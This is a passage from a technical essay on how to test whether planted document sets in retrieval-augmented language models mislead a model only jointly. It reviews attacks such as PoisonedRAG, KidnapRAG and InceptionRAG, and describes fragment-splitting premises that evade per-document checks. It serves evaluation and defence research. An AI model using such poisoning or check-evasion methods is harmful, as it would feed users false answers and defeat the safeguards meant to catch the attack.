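| From an earlier method | 1.26 | 1.61 | 1.72 |
| After one round of rewriting | 2.39 | 3.28 | 3.57 |
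| After three rounds | 2.86 | 3.65 | 3.91 |

Evidence from the earlier method had almost no effect, so the effect depends on the quality of the supporting text. The percentages can also give the wrong impression, because GPT-5's average rating for obvious falsehoods rose by 140% but stayed below the midpoint of the scale, which means the model still leaned towards disbelief.

Experts judged 89.5% of the invented evidence credible, which suggests that much of it is plausible on its own. But each item supports the claim directly, and the construction doesn't require the model to combine items. A fact-checker with access to the supposed sources could also expose an item as fabricated, whereas the same check on the posts in Generative Montage would find that each one is true.

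### Does minimality fit a gradual effect?

Suppose a model gives the target answer in 1% of runs without planted documents, and each planted document triples the odds of that answer, whatever else is in the prompt.

| Planted documents | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with the target answer | 1% | 3% | 8% | 21% | 45% | 71% |

Whether a set is subset-minimal depends on the thresholds, even when the documents and the model stay the same. With the thresholds used earlier, h = 70% and l = 10%, the set of five isn't subset-minimal, because any four of its documents still mislead the model in 45% of runs. If the evaluator raises l to 50%, the set becomes subset-minimal. With h = 40% and l = 25%, any four of the documents form a subset-minimal set.

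We can calculate how strong a document has to be to pass. Removing it must take the success rate from at least h to at most l, so it must multiply the odds by at least

[h ÷ (1 − h)] ÷ [l ÷ (1 − l)].

With thresholds of 70% and 10%, adding the last document must multiply the odds of the target answer by at least (7/3) ÷ (1/9) = 21. If the documents act independently and each leans only slightly towards that answer, no single one can do this. A wide gap between the thresholds therefore rules out sets that work only by accumulating weak evidence, however many documents the attacker plants.

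Whether that is a fault depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Excluding the set of five is right for testing whether the documents depend on each other, since each document has the same effect on the odds with or without the others. But it would be a mistake when testing whether an attack can get past a check that examines documents one at a time, because each document alone works in only 3% of runs, while all five together work in 71%. The weaker condition that no document is sufficient alone suits that purpose better.

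Real results raise the same difficulty. In the conversation study, the premise spread over ten fragments doesn't count as a working attack at h = 70%. At h = 30% and l = 20%, ten fragments count as a working attack and three count as a failure, but six fall between the thresholds. An evaluator who wants a verdict should at least fix the thresholds before running the test.

The deletion experiment in the follow-up paper gives a rough answer for feeds of true posts. It tested six small models on 223 feeds, chosen because they had already misled another model. On average, a model accepted the rumour in about 60% of the feeds. Deleting the post that had the strongest effect when shown alone reversed the verdict in 15.5% of all feeds, or about 26% of those where the model had accepted the rumour. Deleting one of the other posts at random reversed it in 4.8% of all feeds, or about 8% of those where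 the model had accepted the rumour.

In a subset-minimal feed, deleting any post would reverse the verdict. So at most about 8% of the accepted feeds can be subset-minimal, and the true share is probably lower. Most accepted feeds contain more posts than the attack needs. They may contain smaller minimal sets, but finding those would require deleting several posts at a time.

The feeds might still meet the weaker condition. Hu and colleagues ran the right experiment to check this, showing the models each post on its own. However, they report how much the posts changed the models' beliefs, not how often a single post was enough for a model to accept the rumour.

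## How do you test that the effect needs the whole set?

Questions that seem to need two documents often need only one. One HotpotQA question asks what the goalkeeper Kasper Schmeichel's father was voted to be by a football statistics organisation in 1992. The question is meant to require two articles, one that identifies the father as Peter Schmeichel and another that says Peter was voted the world's best goalkeeper. But a model can answer from the second article alone, because it is the only passage in the model's context that mentions a vote by that organisation in 1992.

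Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, found this kind of shortcut in 26 of 50 randomly chosen questions in which one article leads to the other. They then added documents that would lead any model taking the shortcut to a wrong answer, without changing the right answer. The share of questions that a standard model answered exactly right fell from 42.3% to 26.7%, so it had often answered without connecting the two articles.

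The same can happen with two planted premises that are meant to work together, so an evaluator has to run the model on each premise separately.

### The procedure

1. Fix the question, target answer, model, prompt and background documents, as well as the thresholds h and l.
2. Run the model on the documents it would retrieve without the attack. If it already gives the target answer, drop the question.
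3. Run the full planted set with the background documents. Continue only if the success rate reaches h.
4. Run every proper subset, including the empty one, with the same background.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the documents in different orders.
6. Repeat step 4 with neutral text in place of the removed documents.
7. Test the sets that pass again, on fresh runs and without changing anything.

Step 1 rules out other causes of a changed answer. The retriever must not run again after a document is removed, because it would replace it with another, perhaps one that contains the correct answer. Dahal and Xiong also keep the remaining passages in their original order.

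Step 2 excludes questions that the model would have got wrong anyway. Llama 3 gave the target answer for 27 of Dahal and Xiong's split-knowledge candidates, but it had already given that answer for four of them before the attack. The empty subset in step 4 doesn't replace this check, because it lacks the genuine documents that the planted ones pushed out of the prompt.

Step 7 rules out luck. An attacker who tries 25 versions of a text and keeps the first one that works has chosen it because of one successful run, so it takes new runs to show how often it works.

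### Four contexts for two passages

Dahal and Xiong's split-knowledge test, with a genuine passage A and a planted passage B, is the smallest complete version of step 4. In a strict case, each failure excludes a different explanation:

| Passages in the prompt | Target answer? | What the result excludes |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and the others | Yes | |
| A and the others | No | The genuine evidence already misleads the model |
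| B and the others | No | The planted passage is sufficient alone |
| Only the others | No | The answer comes from the other passages or the model's memory |

In a stronger version, the model must also have given a different answer before the attack.

A case can be strict only if both A and B reach the prompt. With Contriever as the retriever, this happened for 149 of the 311 candidates. An evaluator should record this number, because otherwise cases where the retriever missed a document will look like cases where the two documents together failed to mislead the model.

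One run per context is too few to classify a single question. Suppose the true success rate is 50% with both passages and 20% in each of the other three contexts. A single run of each would give the strict pattern with probability 0.5 × 0.8³ ≈ 0.26, although the planted passage works alone a fifth of the time. A single run can also miss a real effect. If both passages together work in 70% of runs, this will happen 30% of the time.

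The same design works for two planted documents. Each additional document doubles the number of contexts, so a set of four needs 16, one for the full set and one for each of its 15 proper subsets.

### Removing a document changes more than its content

Deleting a document also shortens the prompt and moves the remaining documents. Language models often fail to use a piece of information in a long context, so a planted document might fail to mislead the model on its own only because of its position. Repeating the test with the documents in other orders rules out this explanation.

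Ten documents can be arranged in more than 3.6 million orders. An evaluator can't try them all, but can draw a new order at random for each run. The success rate is then an average over orders, which can hide the effect of particular ones. If a smaller set succeeds a few times, the evaluator should check whether the same document came first each time and, if it did, do separate runs with that document first.

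Replacing a removed document with neutral text of the same length rules out effects of length and spacing. For example, the split instruction in *Divide and Inject* failed completely in one test unless filler surrounded the fragments. Suppose that filler had been one of the attacker's documents. Deleting it would have stopped the attack, and an evaluator might have concluded that its content was essential. Replacing it with other harmless text of the same length would have shown that its specific content didn't matter.

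The replacement should match the removed document in length and format but contain neither the correct answer nor the target answer. In the example about OpenAI's CEO, an article about Sam Altman would add evidence for the correct answer, and the smaller set might fail for that reason alone.

Deletion can also change the meaning of what remains. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three sentences: John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, and he sometimes visits San Francisco. Deleting the second sentence changes the meaning of "he" from Charlie to John. Whole documents depend on each other less than neighbouring sentences do, but a document that refers to "the previous announcement" has the same problem. If deletion and replacement give different results, the evaluator should report both and not count the set as subset-minimal.

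### How many runs are enough?

If a smaller set never produces the target answer in 20 runs, its true success rate could still be about 14%. At that rate, 20 failures in a row have a probability of 0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05. More generally, n runs without a success rule out, at 95% confidence, any rate above

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

An evaluator needs 59 runs without a success to show that the rate is at most 5%, or 29 to show that it is at most 10%, the threshold used earlier. The full set needs fewer runs because its rate should be high. For example, 18 successes in 20 runs are enough to show that its rate is above 70%.

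Four documents have 15 proper subsets, and the test of each has its own chance of a misleading result. The usual correction divides the permitted error of 5% by 15, which raises the number of runs from 59 to 112 per subset, or 1,680 in total.

The correction is needed to state upper limits for all 15 rates with 95% confidence that every limit holds, but not to conclude that every subset fails. If one subset's true success rate were above 5%, the whole set could pass the test only if that subset failed 59 times in a row. The chance of that is below 5%, however many other subsets there are.

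The table shows the number of runs for one question, with a limit of 5% and no successes.

| Planted documents | Proper subsets | All subsets, uncorrected | All subsets, corrected | Leave-one-out only, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 177 | 240 | 118 |
| 3 | 7 | 413 | 679 | 177 |
| 4 | 15 | 885 | 1,680 | 236 |
| 5 | 31 | 1,829 | 3,906 | 295 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 60,357 | 198,462 | 590 |

Testing with both deletion and neutral text roughly doubles these numbers. Running all the tests for a few dozen questions is manageable with sets of up to five documents, but usually not with sets of ten.

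Requiring no successes is also too strict. If each of the 15 subsets had a true rate of 1%, the chance of no success in 885 runs would be about 1 in 7,000, so nearly every genuine joint set with those rates would fail the test. An evaluator can instead allow one success in 93 runs or two in 124, which also show that a rate is at most 5%. The evaluator has to choose between these rules before the runs, because someone who keeps adding runs until the result looks right can eventually pass a set that should fail.

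Running each subset five times first saves most of the work, because this is enough to reject most unsuitable sets. A subset that misleads the model half the time has only a 3% chance of failing all five runs. The final test must use new runs, because some unsuitable sets pass screening by luck. Suppose an evaluator screens 100 sets, each with a subset that misleads the model in 15% of runs. In about four of the sets, that subset will fail 20 runs in a row by chance, but it will probably succeed at least once in another 20.

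All of this assumes that the runs are independent. If a model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, is set to zero, the model gives almost the same answer to the same prompt every time, so 59 repeats provide hardly more information than one. The evaluator then has to vary the order of the documents, the neutral text or the wording of the question, and the limit applies to that mixture of prompts.

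If you run 59 questions once each instead of one question 59 times, the results limit only the average rate across questions. A smaller set could still mislead the model every time on up to 5% of them.

### Which subsets can an evaluator skip?

Leave-one-out tests are enough if adding a planted document never weakens the attack, which isn't true of the three announcements about OpenAI's CEO. For a large set, an evaluator can look for smaller subsets that work by testing some at random. If 5% of the smaller subsets of a ten-document set worked, a random sample of 59 would include at least one working subset about 95% of the time. The sample would probably miss a single working pair, because it covers only about 6% of the 1,023 smaller subsets.

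An unchanged answer in a leave-one-out test is also easy to misread, because the model may still need the removed fact and be getting it from another copy. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied long reports in which the same fact often appears both in a chart and in the text. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and hid one copy of the fact, then every copy. Across four models, 41% to 56% of the answers survived the loss of one copy but not the loss of all of them, though the samples were small, with 25 to 32 answers per model.

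A test of planted documents must check for copies of a premise in the background documents as well as in the set. If a genuine document already contains the premise, the planted version will seem unnecessary. Removing all copies together shows whether the answer depends on the premise, though not which copy the model used, as Yuan and colleagues point out.

Delta debugging automates such removals. *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* (Cleve and Zeller, 2000) uses it to find the part of an input that makes a program fail. The algorithm splits the input in half and tests each half. If one half still causes the failure, it discards the other and repeats the process. If neither does, it uses smaller pieces, testing each piece alone and then everything except that piece. It stops when removing any single remaining part prevents the failure. In one case, an 896-line web page crashed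 the Mozilla browser, and the algorithm reduced the page to a single line in 57 runs. Researchers have since applied the method to machine learning. *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization* (2020), for example, removes parts of a model's input while its prediction stays the same.

With ten documents, the algorithm needs at most 10² + 3 × 10 = 130 tests instead of 1,023. But it guarantees only that removing any single document from the final set would end the effect, a property Cleve and Zeller call 1-minimal. *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment* (2025) describes such a result as locally optimal, because there may be a smaller set that still produces the effect but that the algorithm can't reach by removing one document at a time.

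Given four documents, A to D, the algorithm first tests the pairs AB and CD, then each document alone, then each group of three. If none of these misleads the model, it returns the full set without having tested AC, AD, BC or BD, any of which might mislead the model.

The same test on a language model can succeed once and fail the next time, a problem that most software doesn't have. Suppose the algorithm runs ten subsets once each, and each has a 10% chance of producing the target answer. There is a 65% chance that at least one will produce it, and the algorithm will then discard documents that the attack needs. So each test should be run several times.

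Delta debugging is still useful for finding candidates. Given two versions of a premise and one link, it returns the link and one of the versions. The evaluator can remove that version and run the algorithm again to find the other minimal set. The evaluator then has to run the full subset test on each candidate.

### Mentioned or endorsed?

For every run, the evaluator has to decide whether the model endorsed the target answer or only mentioned it. Text matching and Dahal and Xiong's judge model, GPT-4o mini, also gave different results in tests other than the HotpotQA one with a single planted passage. The judge was given the question, the target answer, the correct answer and the response, but not the condition that produced the response. Each row in the table covers 100 questions without any defence.

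| Question set | Planted passages | Contains the target | Judged as endorsing it | Judge uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 1 | 60 | 35 | 9 |
| HotpotQA | 5 | 96 | 77 | 10 |
| Natural Questions | 1 | 64 | 42 | 11 |
| Natural Questions | 5 | 92 | 59 | 25 |

In the first row, even if all nine uncertain responses were endorsements, text matching would have overstated the attack's success by 16 percentage points.

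Dahal and Xiong also labelled 100 responses without knowing the model, method or condition. They agreed with the judge on whether a response endorsed the target answer in 64 of the 69 cases where the judge gave a definite verdict. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The judge was uncertain about another 26 responses, and the remaining five had no target answer. The sample deliberately included many difficult cases, so the judge is probably more reliable on ordinary ones. The judge was much less reliable at deciding whether a response was correct, with a kappa of 0.40.

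Text matching can make a subset test miss a real joint effect or produce a false one. A model that reads only the premise "Argentina won the 2016 Olympic Games" might reply that Argentina won the Olympics but that it can't tell who won the World Cup. Text matching would count this reply as a success for the premise alone, so the evaluator would wrongly reject a real joint effect. If the model reads the full set and mentions the target only to reject it, text matching would count that as a success too, and the evaluator could report a joint effect that doesn't exist. Dahal and Xiong's counts of strict cases rely on text matching, so a judge might have found more or fewer.

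A cautious evaluator can count uncertain responses as successes for the smaller sets and as failures for the full set, which makes the test harder to pass. Reading every apparent success of a smaller set also helps. If the judge wrongly reported an endorsement in 2% of runs, a subset that never misled the model would still have a 70% chance of at least one apparent success in 59 runs. There should be few enough apparent successes to check by hand.

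### Why attribution scores can't replace the test

Attribution methods score each document's influence on the answer, usually with far fewer runs than a full subset test. One well-known method, ContextCite, repeatedly removes sources at random, keeping each with probability one half, and records how likely the model is to give its original response. It then fits a linear model in which each source adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of that response, and uses these amounts as the scores.

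Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that 32 random removals could be enough for their method, ContextCite, even with a 98-sentence prompt. ContextCite also works well for finding a single culprit, ranking an injected instruction as the most influential source in the prompt more than 95% of the time.

But a score for each document can't show whether the effect depends on having the documents together. The table compares three invented pairs. All three raise the success rate from 2% to 70%, but in different ways. The Shapley value, another common score, averages what a document adds over every order in which the documents could arrive. The linear score is what a ContextCite-style fit would give each document if it weighted all four contexts equally.

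| Pair | Neither | One alone | Both | Drop when one is removed | Shapley value | Linear score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 2% | 2% | 70% | 68 points | 34 points | 2.4 |
| Independent | 2% | 18% | 70% | 52 points | 34 points | 2.4 |
| Redundant | 2% | 70% | 70% | 0 points | 34 points | 2.4 |

The Shapley values and linear scores are the same for a pair that works only jointly and for one in which either document is enough. Both methods average over contexts, and the average is the same whether a document adds everything when the other is present or everything when it is absent. (ContextCite also shrinks its scores towards zero, but it would shrink them equally here.)

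Leave-one-out scores separate the pairs in the table, but they give both redundant documents a score of zero, even though each can mislead the model alone. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same problem in teams of AI agents. If every agent has a clone, removing any one agent changes nothing, so all of them seem useless.

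In one of ContextCite's examples, a model was asked which artist had worked with King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011, and it answered Steven Wilson. ContextCite gave a score of 7.96 to a source on the album's release and 5.17 to one on his work with King Crimson. The answer should depend on both facts, but the scores would also fit a case where either fact was enough by itself.

The poor fit can be a warning. For the joint pair in the table, the linear model predicts a success rate of 6% with one document and 42% with both, but the real rates are 2% and 70%. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their linear model to fail when many sources contain the same information, and suggest checking its predictions on removals that it wasn't fitted to. With larger joint sets, the random removals may not show the effect at all. For a set of four, only one in 16 random selections contains every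 document, so there is a 13% chance that none of 32 selections does.

Shapley values have further problems in RAG. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that they are feasible to calculate only for small numbers of documents. One step in its approach also assumes that the documents are independent, which it calls unrealistic because texts retrieved for the same question tend to overlap.

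Other methods score combinations directly. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a review that says an actor's work "never fails to impress". When words are scored one at a time, "never" and "fails" each get a positive score, while SPEX identifies the pair as a double negative. It can search for such combinations among about 1,000 words or documents by assuming that only a few combinations matter. A successor, *ProxySPEX* (2025), needs about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX.

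These methods are good for finding suspicious combinations in a long prompt, but they don't reduce the number of runs needed for small sets. SPEX needs several thousand runs with its published settings, while ten documents have only 1,024 possible selections to test. The methods also estimate the size of an effect across many random selections, which doesn't establish that every smaller selection fails to mislead the model, as subset-minimality requires.

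Some detectors based on attribution look for repetition instead. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe one in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* that raises an alarm when the same influential words recur in several retrieved documents. They tested it on PoisonedRAG, an attack it suits because all five passages contain the target answer. The two World Cup premises contain much less repetition.

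### Do the documents look plausible?

A set can pass every test so far even if any reader would reject its documents. An evaluator can measure whether each document is plausible on its own by asking people to rate planted and clean documents without telling them which is which.

*SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) studies a single-document attack, but its human evaluation is a useful example to follow. Ten people with experience in language research rated 600 documents in random order, 150 each from a clean collection, the new attack and two older attacks. They scored each document's fluency, coherence, apparent plausibility and suspiciousness from 1 to 5. A document was flagged if its combined suspiciousness score was at least 4.

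| Documents | Apparent plausibility | Suspiciousness | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4.38 | 1.42 | 7.3% |
| SilentRetrieval | 3.71 | 1.94 | 14.7% |
| PoisonedRAG | 3.12 | 3.58 | 56.7% |
| An earlier attack with garbled text | 2.31 | 4.24 | 83.3% |

The clean documents are essential, because people flag some harmless texts too. In a smaller study, Qian asked three people with experience editing Wikipedia whether planted passages would survive a first review. They thought 78% of the SilentRetrieval passages would. But the study included no genuine passages, so we can't tell whether 78% is lower than the rate for genuine ones.

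In the main study, raters flagged SilentRetrieval's documents twice as often as clean ones. The difference wasn't statistically significant (p ≈ 0.064), but Qian rightly doesn't take this as proof that people can't tell the two kinds apart. The data are compatible with a true gap from about zero to 14 percentage points. A study would need about 280 documents per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the observed size. To show that planted documents are as plausible as clean ones, an evaluator should decide beforehand how large a gap is acceptable, then collect enough ratings to rule out a larger one.

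Even a small difference in flag rates matters for a set that needs all its documents. If readers flag each document independently 14.7% of the time, they will flag at least one of five in 55% of cases, compared with 32% at the 7.3% rate for clean documents.

Testing a joint set calls for some changes to this design:

- Pair each planted document with a clean one of similar length, style and subject, so that raters can't use these differences as clues.
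- Show each rater only one document from a set. Someone who sees two premises may notice the conclusion and judge them as a pair.
- Don't reveal the question or the target answer, which a reader checking a single document wouldn't know.
- Have one group rate the documents by reading alone and another with access to a search engine. The claim that Argentina won the 2016 Olympic Games might pass with some readers in the first group, but hardly with anyone in the second.

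A separate group of people should rate the full sets. If they flag a set much more often than others flag its individual documents, reviewing the retrieved documents together would catch attacks that reviewing them one by one misses.

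## Do published attacks pass the test?

Few published attacks have gone through the full test, and those that have mostly fail it. Researchers usually report how often a whole set works, and remove parts only to show that each one helps. Dahal and Xiong come closest to running the full test, on PoisonedRAG and on their own split-knowledge probe, which was meant to need two passages.

### One PoisonedRAG passage is nearly always enough

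Dahal and Xiong reran the model with each planted passage by itself on every question where PoisonedRAG had produced the target answer. They call a single passage sufficient if at least one of these runs still gave the target answer. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B, with 100 questions in each row.

| Question set | Passages planted per question | Texts retrieved | Target answers | One passage sufficient |
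|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 1 | 5 | 60 | 57 |
| HotpotQA | 5 | 5 | 96 | 96 |
| HotpotQA | 1 | 10 | 59 | 55 |
| HotpotQA | 5 | 10 | 78 | 77 |
| Natural Questions | 1 | 5 | 64 | 60 |
| Natural Questions | 5 | 5 | 92 | 91 |

In the three rows with five planted passages, at least one passage worked by itself in 264 of the 266 successes. Other models gave similar results. With five passages per HotpotQA question, Llama 3.1 70B gave the target answer 95 times, and one passage was enough every time. For Mistral 7B, one passage was enough in at least 94% of successes in every setting.

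The exceptions in the rows with one planted passage are probably questions on which something other than that passage led the model to give the target answer. In the first row, the model gave that answer to 14 of the 60 questions before the attack.

This isn't surprising, because Zou and colleagues built each PoisonedRAG passage to work without the others. But the extra passages probably still help by pushing genuine texts out of the prompt. Each HotpotQA prompt contained five retrieved texts, all of them planted. When Dahal and Xiong kept one passage and deleted the other four, no genuine text was left to contradict it. When only one passage was planted, genuine texts usually appeared beside it, and the attack succeeded on 60 questions instead of 96. So on at least 36 questions, the attack succeeded with five planted passages but not with one.

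In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a true statement reduces the effect of a false one. They gave six open-weight models multiple-choice questions and looked only at those that a model answered correctly without documents. A single false statement led the models to the wrong answer it supported in 75.4% of cases. When the prompt also included a true statement about the same fact, the rate fell to 21.0%. The rate was 38.1% when the false statement came first and 3.9% when the true one did.

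One passage can be enough to mislead a model when it is the only text in the prompt, but not when it appears among genuine texts. An evaluator who reports that one passage was enough should also report what other text was in the prompt.

### A probe that was meant to need two passages

Dahal and Xiong's split-knowledge probe mostly failed to produce the intended joint effect. With the retriever Contriever and Llama 3 8B, 27 of the 311 candidates produced the target answer. In 17 of those 27, the planted passage could produce it without the genuine evidence it was supposed to need, and only seven were strict cases.

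The remaining three cases fit neither description. The model may have taken the answer from other passages or from memory, since four of the 27 weren't new errors caused by the attack.

The count is low partly because retrieval brought both passages into the prompt for only 149 of the 311 candidates. The seven strict cases are 4.7% of those 149 and 2.3% of all 311. Ordinary PoisonedRAG passages, which were not designed to combine with others, produced one or two new strict cases per 100 HotpotQA questions in three of the four settings. Writing passages for a joint effect may therefore have helped very little, although these counts are too small for a firm comparison.

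Changing the retriever to BGE left two strict cases among 18 target answers. Changing the model to Llama 3.1 70B left none among 18.

The samples are small. Seven cases out of 27 are compatible with a true share of about 13% to 45% of successes, and zero out of 18 is compatible with a true share as high as 15%.

The labels behind the strict counts are also uncertain because they come from text matching. Of the 60 target answers in the first row of the PoisonedRAG table, the judge model confirmed only 35 as endorsements. If the same share applied here, about four of the seven strict cases would remain. Text matching can also miss strict cases, so the true number could instead be higher than seven.

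The experiment also used a fixed list of passages, all written in the same way for the same kind of question. An attacker who tried many wordings might find more pairs that work only together, but the experiment can't show how often such an attacker would succeed. The seven cases suggest that joint effects can happen, and the 17 cases show that intending to create a joint effect is poor evidence of having created one.

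### Removing documents from KidnapRAG

KidnapRAG leads a search agent from one planted document to the next until the agent reaches an instruction to give the target response. Choi and colleagues removed each kind of document in turn. They also merged the text of all the documents into one, a control that most studies of planted sets lack. The table shows success rates in per cent on HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA, in that order. All three benchmarks contain questions that require several facts.

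| Planted documents | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 3.3 70B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete attack | 39 / 66 / 54 | 64 / 78 / 62 | 51 / 57 / 46 |
| Without the first document | 21 / 30 / 23 | 18 / 45 / 23 | 9 / 33 / 13 |
| Without the middle documents | 28 / 54 / 54 | 51 / 64 / 39 | 19 / 32 / 36 |
| Without the final document | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| All text merged into one document | 12 / 41 / 22 | 19 / 37 / 23 | 6 / 25 / 8 |

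Only the final document is always necessary. The others usually help, but the attack often works without them, and for Qwen2.5-32B on 2WikiMultihopQA the middle documents made no difference. Only Llama 3.3 70B on MuSiQue reaches the 70% threshold used earlier, and there the attack still succeeds on 64% of questions without the middle documents, well above the 10% threshold. The attack on QwQ-32B with HotpotQA comes closest to needing every document. These are averages over 100 questions, so the attack may have needed all the documents for some questions.

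The loss from removing the middle documents is probably a little overstated, because Choi and colleagues reported the complete attack with whichever number of middle documents had worked best on the same questions. They also planted five versions of each document and removed all five together. Removing a single version would probably have changed little, so the full collection of planted texts is highly redundant.

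The table doesn't include a test of the final document alone, but some of the attacks that Choi and colleagues used for comparison come close to one. These gave the agent the final document's instruction directly, in response to its own searches. On Qwen2.5-32B, the best of them succeeded on 35%, 61% and 53% of questions, almost as often as the complete attack, so the instruction accounted for nearly all of the attack's success. On Llama 3.3 70B, the best of them succeeded on only 16%, 21% and 18%, so how the agent reached the instruction mattered much more.

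The result for the merged document supports the same conclusion, since it did worse than the complete attack in all nine cases. Choi and colleagues conclude that the attack depends on steering the agent step by step. But the agent also reads far more planted text in the complete attack, because each new search brings up another batch of planted documents on a topic that no genuine document covers. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of this repeated exposure from the effect of the documents' order.

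### The missing runs for InceptionRAG

InceptionRAG, the attack with the World Cup pair, is the clearest candidate for working only as a whole. But Zhang and colleagues report no run with only one of its two documents, in the main experiments or the appendices. They varied the added text, the number of copies, the retriever and the wording of the user's question, but always planted at least one document of each kind, so their results don't show whether the attack passes the test.

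Two of their experiments come close to running this test. In the retrieval tests, only one of the two documents reached the prompt for 3% of MS MARCO questions, but they don't report how the model answered those. They also had the model answer from each document separately and then took a majority vote. The attack's success rate fell, which is consistent with the documents working only together. But it would have fallen even if each document were sufficient alone, because two planted documents can't outvote eight genuine ones.

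The document with the false fact about the stand-in is the most likely to work alone, because it contains the target answer. In the appendix examples, it also contains the user's question, which makes it more plausible that the document would work alone. One such document includes both the question about the number of *Chicago Fire* episodes and the claim that a season of *Seattle Fire* has 26. A model could answer "26" from that document without using the link. The example also fits badly with the paper's description of each document as apparently unrelated to the question.

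*MisleadQA* gives a rough idea of how often this kind of mistake happens. Wang and colleagues also tested true statements about the wrong person, place or time, such as who won an award in a different year. When given only such a statement, the models chose the wrong answer it suggested in 29.3% of cases. When they were also given a true statement about the right subject, the rate was 0.9%. When asked directly whether the misleading statement applied to the question, the models correctly answered no in 62.4% of cases.

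At least eight of the ten documents in the InceptionRAG prompts were genuine. If one of them clearly answered the question, the false fact alone might rarely mislead the model. The copied question and the text claiming authority could then increase how often the model is misled. *MisleadQA* uses a multiple-choice format, so its rates can't be applied directly to free answers.

Zhang and colleagues already used about 42 queries to the target system per question. The missing runs, with each document alone and the background alone, would have added only three queries per question for a first check, though a reliable result for any one question would need many more.

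### Are stronger models easier to mislead?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that better reasoning makes a model more vulnerable to their attack. On Natural Questions, the attack succeeded on 88.0% of questions with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 46.0% with Llama 2 7B. They argue that small models often fail to connect the two documents, while larger ones draw the false conclusion.

The split-knowledge probe suggests the opposite, with seven strict cases on the 8-billion-parameter Llama and none on the 70-billion-parameter one. Both models read the same saved prompts. If they were equally prone to strict cases, all seven would fall on the same model only about 1 time in 64. But if a few of the labels are wrong, the difference could plausibly be due to chance.

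The difference in success criteria explains at most part of the disagreement between the two studies. Zhang and colleagues count every question on which the pair works, including any on which one document would have been enough, while Dahal and Xiong exclude those from their strict count. A stronger model could in principle give the target answer more often and still produce fewer strict cases, because single documents mislead it too. But the larger Llama gave the target answer less often even by the looser count, for 18 candidates compared with 27 for the smaller one.

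The premises also differ in who wrote them. In InceptionRAG, the attacker plants both and can write them to fit each other. In the split-knowledge probe, one is a genuine passage that supports the correct answer to the original question, and a model that is better at combining facts may use it to reach that answer instead. Before the attack, the larger Llama matched the reference answer exactly for 111 of the 311 candidates, and the smaller one for 53.

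The text that InceptionRAG adds to its premises may matter even more. Without it, the attack's average success rate over the three question sets was 43% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 49% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 46% on Grok 4 Fast. These rates are close together even though the models differ considerably in ability, and the reasoning model isn't the most vulnerable. With the added text, the rates range only from 82% to 87%. The claim about reasoning therefore rests mainly on the contrast between these commercial models and small open ones.

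Zhang and colleagues don't report results for the small models when the premises appear without added text. Some of that text tells the model how to reason, so the gap could come from larger models following instructions better, a possibility the paper mentions. They also don't report how the small models respond to direct false claims. If Llama 2 7B ignored those just as often, its low rate would have little to do with chains of reasoning.

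I expect reasoning ability to have some effect, but it could make a model either easier or harder to mislead. A model has to connect the premises to be misled by them, and larger models seem better at applying a rule stated in the prompt. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, gave models old evidence and told them when it had stopped applying. Qwen2.5 72B changed its answer correctly in all 50 cases and Llama 3.1 70B in at least 47, while smaller models improved less. But a stronger model may know enough to reject a false premise. Which effect is larger probably depends on how easy the premises are to check.

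Tests with a single planted document don't show that stronger models are generally easier to mislead. Zhurekbay and colleagues compared four cheaper models with four stronger ones. Averaged over the question sets, each of the five attacks succeeded 11 to 30 percentage points less often on the stronger group. There were large exceptions. For example, an instruction-style document misled GPT-5.2 more often than any other model in the test. Ahmed and colleagues tested outdated documents and found no consistent effect of model size. One such document overturned 74 of the 83 medical answers that GPT-5.5 had got right without it.

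As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of joint document sets on models released in the second half of the year. Wang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to check their questions, but ran the experiment on older models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Neither the 88.0% on Gemini 2.0 Flash nor the absence of strict cases on Llama 3.1 70B is a good guide to how current models would respond.

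## Which defences work when no single document looks harmful?

A defence can stop a joint attack without recognising any document as harmful. If a planted set is subset-minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it misleads the model, the defence only has to discard one of its documents or keep the model from reading them all together. But correct answers often depend on several documents too, so the same defence can also prevent those. Defences that look for groups of similar documents work best against repetition, and an attack that spreads its premises across documents doesn't need to repeat anything.

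### Checks on one document at a time

Giovanny and colleagues prove that a joint attack can get past checks that examine each fragment separately. They apply three checks to the kind of stored conversation described earlier:

- A hash, which is a short fingerprint of the stored text, reveals any change to the history since the previous turn.
- A register of expected sources reveals retrieved documents and tool outputs that came from somewhere else.
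- A filter looks for wording that orders the model to accept a claim.

According to the theorem, an attacker can build a set of fragments that triggers none of these checks. In the proof, the attacker splits a false premise into fragments that agree with the stored history or come from a registered source, contain no orders, and don't mislead the model individually. The first two properties rule out everything the checks detect. The checks raised no alarm in 120 sessions with two kinds of split attack.

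The theorem doesn't imply that such an attack succeeds, because the model may not put the fragments together. It also covers only these three checks. None of them tests whether a fragment is true, so a fact-checker could still catch a false premise.

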